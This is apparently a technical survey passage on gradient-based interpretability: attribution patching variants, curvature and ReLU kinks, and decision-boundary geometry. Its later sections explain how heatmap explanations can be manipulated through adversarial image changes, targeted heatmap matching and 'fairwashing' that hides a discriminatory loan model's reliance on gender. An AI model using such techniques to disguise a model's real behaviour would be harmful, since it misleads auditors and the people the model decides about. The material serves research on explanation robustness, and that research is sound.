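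Averaging also lets researchers use scores whose gradient is always zero at the original prompt. One popular example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predicted probabilities are from the unpatched model's. Without a patch the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero for every component, however important.

Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task after they replace the activations on all connections outside the circuit with those from the other prompt. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits, but circuits chosen by real patching were sometimes more faithful than either. They found that a circuit could share most of its components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing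 facts stored in language models, uses EAP-IG instead of plain EAP because gradients saturate.

### New rules for the backward pass

More recent methods change how the gradient travels backward through the network, so that one backward pass is enough. Many of them descend from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply the idea to patching. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from a modified backward pass:

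- It treats attention weights as constants.
- It treats the denominator of each normalization layer (a layer that rescales activations to a standard size) as a constant.
- For the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, which multiply their input by a number between 0 and 1, it treats that number as a constant.
- Where the network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, it halves the gradient.

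Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Correlation does not measure scale, so estimates that were all three times too large would still correlate perfectly with the true effects.

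RelP does not solve the two-key problem. It treats attention weights as constant, so the predicted cut in the example is exactly zero, and every query and key gets a score of zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the running sum of layer outputs. RelP misses only part of these components' effect, because they can also affect the output without changing where later heads attend.

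The halving rule corrects double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a signal of 3 that feeds both a query, with weight 4, and a key, with weight 5. The score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the signal to zero lowers the score by 180, but gradient times input gives 360. Dividing by two gives the right answer if both factors depend entirely on the same component, but a component that feeds only the query then gets half the credit it should. The rule comes from AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation that Reduan Achtibat and colleagues designed for transformers in 2024.

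Edin and colleagues also show that saturation is only one of two ways in which attention can flatten the gradient. If $u_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial u_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The sum is small if all the other weights $s_k$ are small, as in the two-key example. It is also small if every position with a sizable weight makes the same contribution, so that $g_j$ and $g_k$ are equal. Take weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If either of the first two positions loses its score, its weight shifts to the other and the output stays at 1. The output falls only if both lose their scores. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

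Self-repair is a case of redundant evidence inside a softmax. Actually patching one score at a time therefore misses it too, although it would detect the saturated key. Using a fairly strict definition of self-repair, Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

GIM estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed together. It divides the scores by 2 before the softmax, in the backward pass only, which spreads the weights more evenly and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also freezes the normalization denominators and uses the halving rule. In the two-key example, the flattened softmax would give a predicted cut of at most 0.07, so flattening only partly corrects ordinary saturation.

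On a public circuit-finding benchmark with models of up to 8 billion parameters, GIM had an average performance ratio of 2.13, against 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. The ratio compares a circuit's performance with the full model's, so a value above 1 means the circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to reproduce. On the benchmark's other measure, which penalizes any departure from the full model, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG.

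Edin and colleagues also scored input words and measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the top-scoring ones. For Llama-3.1 8B on a fact-checking task, the drop was 0.46 for gradient times input, 0.50 for IG, 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. AttnLRP did better than GIM on several other combinations of model and dataset. They then left out one part of GIM at a time. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, the drop fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without frozen normalization and to 0.45 without halving, but only to 0.68 without the flattened softmax. The softmax change had a similarly small effect in most other combinations. This suggests that normalization and double counting harm word attributions more than flat attention does.

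### How large the remaining errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured errors in the estimated size of the effects. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimates by the range of the true effects. Over 14 combinations of model and task, the error of plain attribution patching ran from 7 to 69 percent. They also tested a second-order correction, which adds a term for how the slope changes along the patch, and a version that divides the patch into five steps and corrects each one.

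| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |

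GIM has larger errors than plain attribution patching in every row of the table because it estimates joint effects, while the table reports individual effects. These errors don't contradict its good benchmark results.

In the two-key example, a single second-order correction raises the predicted cut only from 0.0005 to 0.003, because both the slope and its rate of change are tiny on the plateau. Dividing the patch into five steps raises the prediction to 0.45, because the later steps start on the steep part of the curve.

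The errors on factual prompts are harder to explain. By completeness, averaging the gradient over enough points between a component's two activations should give the patch effect exactly. Yet for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, averaging over ten points reduced the error on facts only from 52 to 41 percent. Either the output changes very abruptly between those points, or the estimate and the experiment measure slightly different quantities. The factual test also replaced a word with a random one, which may be a larger change than swapping names.

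Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinear operations later in the network, not to the patched component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A repair at one place, such as recomputing a single softmax, therefore cannot remove all of the error. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of an attention head that detects repeated words by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

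The errors are much smaller for single neurons. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. On three tasks, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the total effect. Swapping a neuron's activation changes a single number and disturbs the model only slightly, so a straight line is a better approximation. However, these percentages are totals over thousands of neurons and can hide large errors in a few of them. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error.

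Zhang and colleagues reduced the errors further with 256 real patches per layer. They used 64 of these to estimate the typical error, which they subtracted from the estimates for all the neurons they had not patched. They used the rest to measure the neurons with the largest estimated effects. This left errors of 0.7 to 1.2 percent.

Good results on one kind of model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and finds no significant correlation between them (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that changing direction words in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the real effect was negative.

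### What an altered backward pass describes

The plain gradient is always correct for very small changes to the deployed model, but a modified backward pass loses this guarantee. For example, a normalization layer may divide a vector by its length. Making the vector 1 percent longer does not change the layer's output, and the true gradient correctly predicts no change. A backward pass that treats the length as a constant predicts that the output grows by 1 percent, so it gives the wrong sensitivity.

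Some of the modifications correspond to experiments that could be run on the real model. Holding attention weights constant describes what a component would do if every head kept attending to the same positions. The resulting explanation is true but narrower than it looks, because it leaves out anything the component does by redirecting attention. GradDrop likewise describes the model with one layer's output held at its original value. AtP\*'s recomputed softmax is closer still to the deployed model because it uses the attention weights that the patched model would have.

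The halving rule and GIM's flattened softmax have no such direct interpretation. Halving assumes that both factors depend equally on the component, and the deployed model never uses the flattened softmax. Edin and colleagues describe both as simplifications and say that whether to estimate joint or single effects depends on the causal question. The rules apply to particular kinds of layer, so the scores can also depend on how a network is implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection against DeepLIFT.

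The modified methods are still useful because their estimates can be tested by real patching, which leaves the model's own computation after the patch unaltered. RelP's correlation of 0.956 is therefore evidence about GPT-2 Large itself, even though RelP runs its backward pass on an altered network. But the evidence covers only the components and prompts tested. Someone applying such a method to a new model would need to patch the highest-ranked components and also a sample of the low-ranked ones, since saturation can cause the method to rank important components low. Kramár and colleagues make the second check practical by patching random groups of the remaining components together, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking has missed.

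## Curvature: how quickly the gradient changes direction

On a plateau the gradient is close to zero. On a sharply curved surface it can have any length, but it keeps its direction only within a small neighborhood of the input. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 F/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$, describes how the gradient changes. After a small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla F(x+\delta) \approx \nabla F(x) + H\delta$$

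A linear function has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Researchers often use "curvature" to mean the size of the Hessian, but they also use it for the bending of a level set or of the decision boundary. These three quantities can be very different for the same network and input.

### Three meanings of curvature

A level set contains all the inputs that give the same output, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The curvature of a level set is how quickly this perpendicular direction turns as one moves along the set. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, and a straight line has zero curvature.

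The decision boundary between two classes is also a level set, the one where the difference between the two logits is zero. A confidently classified input lies away from this boundary, on a level set with a higher value, which may curve quite differently.

In the table, $F$ is the difference between two logits and the input is (1, 0). The size of the Hessian $H$ is the greatest length of $Hu$ for any step $u$ of length 1.

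| $F(x_1,x_2)$ | Size of Hessian | Length of gradient | Curvature of level set through the input | Curvature of decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4-x_1^2-x_2^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $100\,(4-x_1^2-x_2^2)$ | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $e^{x_1}-1$ | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1(1+x_2^2)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying a function by 100 multiplies its Hessian by 100 but does not move its contour lines. The exponential function has a larger Hessian than the function in the first row, but its gradient points along $x_1$ everywhere and changes only in length. In the last row, the decision boundary is the straight line $x_1 = 0$, but the level set through the input bends more sharply than any other in the table. A flat decision boundary therefore does not guarantee stable gradients at the inputs people want explained.

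### How fast the direction turns

For a heatmap scaled to its own brightest pixel, only the direction of the gradient matters. Let $n = \nabla F/\|\nabla F\|$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For a step in the direction $u$, the gradient changes at the rate $Hu$. The part of $Hu$ that lies along $n$ makes the gradient longer or shorter, and only the remaining part turns it. Dividing that part by the gradient's length gives the rate at which the direction turns:

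$$D_u n = \frac{Hu - n\,(n^{\top}Hu)}{\|\nabla F\|} = \frac{P H u}{\|\nabla F\|}, \qquad P = I - n n^{\top}$$

The matrix $P$ removes any component along the gradient. If $u$ is tangent to the level set, the output stays constant to first order, and the formula describes how the level set bends. With $n$ input features, the level set has $n-1$ mutually perpendicular directions in which it bends purely towards or away from the gradient. The rates of bending in these directions are the principal curvatures.

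Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) applied this differential geometry to heatmaps in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They observed that the level set must be strongly curved if a small change to an image drastically changes the gradient's direction but leaves the output constant. They used the largest principal curvature to bound how much an explanation can change.

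In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) divide the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient for a related reason. Networks that resist small malicious changes to the input tend to have small gradients, and therefore small Hessians, which makes them look more linear than they may be. The ratio does not change when the output is rescaled, and they penalize it during training. They found that it was similar on training and test images, but the size of the Hessian alone was not. The ratio includes the part of the Hessian that lies along the gradient, so it is an upper limit on the turning rate. For $e^{x_1}-1$, the ratio is 1 even though the gradient never turns.

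### Why saturation can magnify curvature

The same Hessian turns a short gradient much further than a long one, because the gradient's length is in the denominator. Suppose that $Hu$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the gradient. A step of 0.01 along $u$ then adds a sideways component of 0.01 to the gradient. If the gradient has length 10, its direction turns by 0.001 radian, or about 0.06 degrees. If it has length 0.01, the sideways component is as long as the gradient, and the direction turns by 45 degrees.

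The saturating function from earlier, with a tiny ripple in a second feature, shows how this comes about:

$$F = 1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.001\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.001, but its slope goes from 0.1 to −0.1 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 0.031, and the output is the same at both ends of that step. At $x_1 = 0$ the slope along $x_1$ is 5, so the step turns the gradient by only 2.3 degrees. At $x_1 = 1$ the slope along $x_1$ has fallen to 0.034, and the same step turns the gradient by 143 degrees. The ripple's slope is zero halfway through the step, so a map of absolute gradient values at $x_1 = 1$ ranks $x_2$ first at either end and $x_1$ first in the middle, although $x_1$ accounts for practically the whole output throughout.

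Saturation does not always increase curvature. With two classes, softmax shortens the gradient of a confident prediction, but the inputs with a probability of 0.999 are exactly those with one particular logit difference. The probability and the logit difference therefore have the same level sets, with the same curvature. In the formula, the part of the Hessian that remains after applying $P$ shrinks by the same factor as the gradient. Curvature grows only where the large slopes fade and small irregularities remain, as in the ripple example.

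A plateau along one line, as with Miglani and colleagues' harvester photograph, does not necessarily magnify curvature, because the gradient can still have large components in other directions.

### ReLU networks bend only at kinks

Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero and the gradient is constant, so the function bends only at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps.

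Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute how far one can move from an input before reaching a kink. If $z_j$ is the value that enters hidden unit $j$, the distance is

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|}$$

Each fraction is the distance at which unit $j$ would switch if $z_j$ kept its current slope. In deeper layers this slope may change before unit $j$ switches, but only after some other unit has switched, so the smallest fraction is the exact distance to the nearest switch. For example, a unit with $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$ has the value 6 at (1, 1) and a gradient of length 5, so it switches at a distance of 1.2. If another unit has $z = x_1 - 0.99$, the linear piece ends at a distance of 0.01, and the first-order approximation is exact within that distance.

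In practice this region is tiny. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and measured the distance to the nearest kink from 10,000 random points. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of hidden units. For a network with three layers of 64 units, this is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one of its 256 gray levels moves the input by 0.004. Hanin and Rolnick did not test large image networks, which have far more units. If the same rule held for them, even the smallest change an ordinary image file can record would cross into another piece.

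Contrary to a common belief, Hanin and Rolnick also proved that for random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments it was close to one piece per unit at the start and remained of that order during training. One can build a ReLU network with only $3n+4$ units whose output zigzags $2^n$ times, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, but adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the zigzags.

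The gradient can change gradually even when the pieces are small. When a unit switches, the gradient changes by $c\,\nabla z_j$, where $c$ is the slope of the output with respect to that unit's activation. If $c$ is small, the kink is slight, and thousands of slight kinks can add up to a gentle curve, as the sides of a polygon can approximate a circle. Lee and colleagues note that two neighboring pieces can even have the same gradient. The distance to the nearest kink therefore guarantees a stable gradient within that radius, but does not measure how the gradient changes beyond it.

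### Measuring a kink with softplus

To give a kink a finite curvature, researchers replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with a parameter $\beta$ that controls how sharply it bends:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid $\sigma(\beta z)$, and its second derivative is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,(1-\sigma(\beta z))$, which reaches its maximum of $\beta/4$ at $z = 0$. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and this maximum grows without limit. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore describe the kinks of a ReLU network as points of divergent curvature.

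The total turn across a kink stays finite, however. In $F = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ the gradient is (0, 1) for negative $x_1$ and (1, 1) for positive $x_1$, a turn of 45 degrees. With softplus the total turn is still 45 degrees, but most of it happens within a distance of about $4/\beta$. A step of 0.01 centered on $x_1 = 0$ turns the gradient by about 1 degree if $\beta$ is 10 and by 44 degrees if $\beta$ is 1,000.

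The curvature of a ReLU network is thus meaningful only at a specified scale. It is zero at almost every point and infinite at a kink. A well-defined alternative is to measure how far the gradient turns over a step of a given length. This is also the practical measure for heatmaps, since the step can be as long as an input change that viewers would not notice.

### Depth and shattered gradients

Research on training had already found evidence that gradients can vary wildly between inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied why very deep networks were hard to train even when their gradients were a reasonable size. They built networks with a single number as input, 200 ReLU units per layer and random initial weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

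With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk. Neighboring inputs had similar gradients because each kink between them added only a small jump. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

The proof relies on counting the units that two inputs both activate. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. So only half the units that pass on the gradient for one input also pass it on for the other. Each layer halves the overlap, so after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients, taken over random draws of the weights, is $1/2^L$. For 24 layers this is about 0.00000006.

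Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay because they give the gradient a path around the ReLUs that is the same for every input. The correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.001 for 24 layers. If batch normalization is added, the correlation decays much more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the depth. For a network of 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is also divided by ten.

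They found the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They also tested whether shattering hinders training by choosing the initial weights so that a network without skip connections started out computing a linear function. With close to 200 layers, this network learned about as well as one with skip connections, while an ordinary ReLU network did worse than a linear classifier.

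This work is only weak support for the claim, sometimes attributed to it, that it explains why heatmaps are noisy. The theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about shared units suits two unrelated inputs, but two nearly identical photographs activate mostly the same units. The resemblance to white noise also depends on the spacing of the 256 inputs, because on a fine enough grid neighboring inputs fall within one linear piece and have identical gradients. Nearly all modern image networks and transformers also have skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues linked shattering to an exponential number of linear pieces, which Hanin and Rolnick later showed is not typical of random networks. The argument from shared units does not need so many pieces, since a single unit switching in an early layer can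 change a large share of the routes to the output.

### How curved decision boundaries are

Most measurements of curvature in trained networks concern the decision boundary, because it determines how easily someone can fool a classifier. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it, and the smallest such change ends at the nearest point of the boundary. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image describes the boundary there exactly only if that point lies in the same linear piece as the image. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the distance to the boundary calculated from the linear formula at the image is correct if it is no greater than the distance to the edge of the piece. Otherwise the nearest boundary point lies outside the piece, where the gradient may be different.

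Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, gave early, indirect evidence on the boundary's shape by comparing the distance to its nearest point with the distance to it in a random direction. If the boundary is flat enough, the random distance is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input features, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values. Leading image networks followed this rule closely, so Fawzi and colleagues inferred that the networks' boundaries bend little. Their theorem guarantees the rule only for extremely flat boundaries. For CIFAR-10, the radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. The rule may also hold for boundaries that bend more, so the networks' agreement with it does not establish that degree of flatness.

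Fawzi and colleagues fitted the largest possible ball against the boundary at each point, from either side, and defined curvature as one over the smallest radius they obtained. This definition also reflects how close different parts of the boundary are to each other. Two flat, parallel boundaries at a distance of 2 have a curvature of 1, because no ball with a radius above 1 fits between them.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the bending directly. They used two kinds of residual network (a design with skip connections) on CIFAR-10, with a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of each. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each of 100 test images, they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first,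 and so on, up to 50 directions.

The boundary was close in many directions. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of length 0.25 in the nearest direction reduced the normally trained network's accuracy from 95 to 2 percent, and a step of the same length in the tenth direction reduced it to 10 percent. For the adversarially trained network, a step of length 0.5 reduced accuracy from 91 to 65 percent in the nearest direction and to 87 percent in the tenth.

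Paiton and colleagues sampled random mixtures of these directions and found that the distance to the boundary usually grew slowly and smoothly between them, though for some images it grew much more. They left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values. This removed up to 60 percent of the samples for the normally trained network, probably including many of the longest distances.

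To measure curvature, they treated the boundary near a point as the graph of a function that gives one pixel value in terms of all the others. They used the function's first and second derivatives to compute the shape operator, a matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. The main text reports 50 boundary points, but the appendix describes 50 images with ten directions each.

They argue that earlier studies, which projected the Hessian and divided by the gradient's length, got the curvature wrong. They test this on a sphere, where every principal curvature should be $1/r$. For the version of the formula derived above, which Ben Poole and colleagues used in 2016, the reported average errors are exactly $1/(nr)$ in $n$ dimensions. An error of this size would result if all $n-1$ curvatures were correct and the matrix had one additional eigenvalue of zero, for the direction along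 the gradient. The projected formula is therefore sound if one ignores that direction. Another published version, which does not scale the gradient to length 1 before projecting, gives wrong curvatures.

The measurements showed that:

- The boundary between an image and its adversarial version was more curved, on average, than the boundary between two test images.
- Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks the average near the image tended to be negative.
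- The bending was stronger within the directions that the adversarial search had found than within random ones.
- Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images, and mattered much more than the choice of architecture.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples do not come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. The measured distances from the image to the boundary support this better than the curvatures do. A narrow spike would be close to the image in one direction and far away in the perpendicular directions, but the boundary stayed close in dozens of perpendicular directions. A negative average curvature alone could indicate either a spike or a broad bulge towards the image.

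Gradient heatmaps depend on the level sets through the test images, which none of these measurements cover. Lee and colleagues also distinguish stable gradients from resistance to adversarial examples, because a gradient can stay constant over a wide region and still be so steep that a small change to the input reaches the boundary. Adversarial training flattens the boundaries, which could plausibly make heatmaps steadier, but only testing the heatmaps would show whether it does.

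The curvature results also come from networks without ReLUs. Paiton and colleagues trained these networks with ELU, which equals $z$ for positive inputs and $e^z - 1$ for negative ones. They call ELU twice differentiable, which is true except at zero, where the second derivative drops from 1 to 0. The second derivative never exceeds 1, so an ELU network bends gradually over the negative side of each unit instead of abruptly at kinks. Changing the activation hardly affected accuracy, but networks with the same accuracy can have very different slopes at small scales. In a ReLU network the boundary consists of flat facets, so the shape operator would be zero almost everywhere. The finding that the boundary is close in many directions relies on distances rather than second derivatives, so it is more likely to hold for ReLU networks. Testing whether the curvature results hold there too would require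 comparing the directions of ReLU gradients a fixed step apart, and Paiton and colleagues leave non-smooth activations to future work.

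## What sharp curvature does to the explanation of a single input

If the gradient changes direction within a tiny distance, two photographs that look the same can get different heatmaps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested how easily this happens on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labeled correctly. They changed every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale and kept only changes that left the predicted label the same.

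Even random changes disturbed the heatmaps. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8 at random, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30 percent on average, whether the scores came from gradients, IG or DeepLIFT. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would overlap by about 2 percent, so the maps still had something in common. The random changes left the overall shape of the heatmap largely intact but changed which pixels within the highlighted areas scored highest.

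Deliberate changes distorted the explanation much more. An optimizer changed the image in 300 small steps to alter its explanation, for example by lowering the scores of the top pixels or moving the heatmap's center of mass. In one case, the highlights moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still predicted "trailer truck". IG was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

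Ghorbani and colleagues blame this fragility on nonlinearity combined with the large number of inputs. Their simplest example is a weighted sum followed by a curved function, $g(w^\top x)$. If every pixel moves slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up, and the relative change in the gradient grows with the number of pixels. But the level sets of this function are flat, so every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, and a heatmap scaled to a fixed total, as theirs were, would not change.

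In an image with more pixels, a change that no viewer would notice can move the input farther, which gives the gradient more room to turn. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color image by 8/255 moves the input by a distance of 12.2. The same change to a CIFAR-10 image moves it by only 1.7. This difference fits the finding that CIFAR-10 heatmaps were harder to disturb.

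### Matching a heatmap chosen in advance

Dombrowski and colleagues attempted something more ambitious in their 2019 work. They wanted to give an image a heatmap of their own choosing while holding all the class outputs nearly constant. If $h$ is the heatmap, $h^t$ the target and $G$ the list of class outputs, they looked for a changed image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|G(x') - G(x)\|^2$$

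The number $\gamma$ sets the weight given to a change in output. Gradient descent starts from the original image and adjusts its pixels. It would get stuck in a ReLU network, because the slope of a gradient map depends on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere. The steps were therefore computed on a copy of the network with softplus units, and the final image was tested on the original network.

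They ran this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with 100 random ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods:

- the gradient;
- gradient times input;
- IG;
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass;
- layer-wise relevance propagation;
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data.

Each target was the heatmap of another randomly chosen image. In one illustration, a photograph of a dog gets the heatmap of a cat under all six methods. Every image kept its label, the changes to the images were hardly visible, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Results were similar for three other architectures.

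Softmax is nearly flat for confident predictions, so a change of 0.001 in the probabilities could correspond to a larger change in the logits. But in the tests on other architectures, Dombrowski and colleagues also held the logits nearly constant, so a flat softmax can't be the whole explanation.

Heatmaps can become unstable under ordinary noise, even without an attacker, and a search for the worst case doesn't show how often this happens. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. As the noise increased, the correlation between the original and new heatmaps fell faster than the network's accuracy. Producing a particular heatmap chosen in advance, however, takes deliberate manipulation.

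### What the curvature bound guarantees

To explain these results, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gradient's direction can turn. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two inputs on the same level set. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value on that part of the level set, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs within it. The gradient's direction turns at a rate of at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ along the path, so the total turn is at most $|\lambda_{\max}|d$. For example, a circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5, and moving a distance of 1 along it changes the scaled gradient by 0.495, just under the limit of 0.5.

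The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must have softplus units. Dombrowski and colleagues show that $|\lambda_{\max}|$ is at most $\beta C$, where $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus and $C$ depends on the weights. As softplus approaches the ReLU, this limit becomes infinite, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the networks in their experiments.
- Both inputs must give exactly the same output, whereas the manipulated images matched the original output only approximately. The 2020 work removes this condition. It shows that the change in the unscaled gradient is at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of any curve between the inputs.
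- The part of the level set near $p$ must be connected, or there may be no path to follow. For $F = x_1^2$, the inputs with output 0.0001 form two flat sheets, at $x_1 = 0.01$ and $x_1 = -0.01$. The gradients on the two sheets point in opposite directions, although neither sheet bends.
- The gradient must be at least some length $c > 0$ everywhere on that part of the level set. A zero gradient has no direction, and a very short one turns easily. The constant $C$ is proportional to $1/c$, so the guarantee weakens on a plateau.

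Curvature times distance limits how much the gradient's direction can change between two points, but this limit does not establish that curvature caused a particular failure. Two vectors of length 1 never differ by more than 2, so the limit is uninformative once it exceeds 2. High curvature does not guarantee a change in direction either. On a wavy level set, the gradients at two neighboring crests are parallel, however sharply the surface bends between them.

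If a changed heatmap reflects a large change in the gradient's direction over a short path, the theorem implies that the level set bends sharply somewhere along that path. But an invisible change to an image can cover a long distance because it is spread over so many pixels. Over a distance of 12.2, the theorem requires a curvature of only about 0.12 for the gradient to turn by a right angle, which is the curvature of a circle with a radius of almost 9. Even a gently curved level set could therefore give two indistinguishable images very different gradients.

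The proof also covers only the plain gradient, but the experiments changed the heatmaps of five other methods too. Dombrowski and colleagues call curvature "one important culprit", which is about as much as their evidence supports. They also used the bound to motivate a defense that smooths the network's kinks.

### Directions the data do not constrain

Another cause, unrelated to curvature, is that realistic inputs usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Researchers often picture them as lying on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input has features. Training measures the model's output only on data from this surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) points out that the data therefore determine how the output changes along the surface, but not in directions that leave it.

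They illustrate this with a bank whose model scores loan applicants as 0.9 times gender (1 for men and −1 for women) plus 0.1 times income. The discrimination is visible in the gradient. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender now looks negligible in the gradient.

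This score is linear, so its Hessian is zero, its level sets are flat and its gradient is constant. The gradient also correctly predicts what the model would do with an applicant whose taxes did not match their income. But no such applicant exists, and someone who wants to know how the bank treats real people would draw the wrong conclusion from the gradient.

Anders and colleagues prove more generally that, for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target heatmap, some other function gives the same outputs on the data surface but has a gradient close to the target. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and the input has $n$ features, the mean squared error is at most $d/n$, with both maps scaled to values between −0.5 and 0.5. For a surface of 30 dimensions and a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the limit is about 0.01. This guarantee is weak for heatmaps with few bright pixels. If 3 percent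 of the target's values are 0.5 and the rest are zero, a blank map has an error of 0.0075, which is already below the limit.

Their experiments show that the manipulation also works in practice. They trained networks to reproduce the outputs of an original network while producing a heatmap of the number 42 for every image. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the heatmaps closely resembled the target even on test images.

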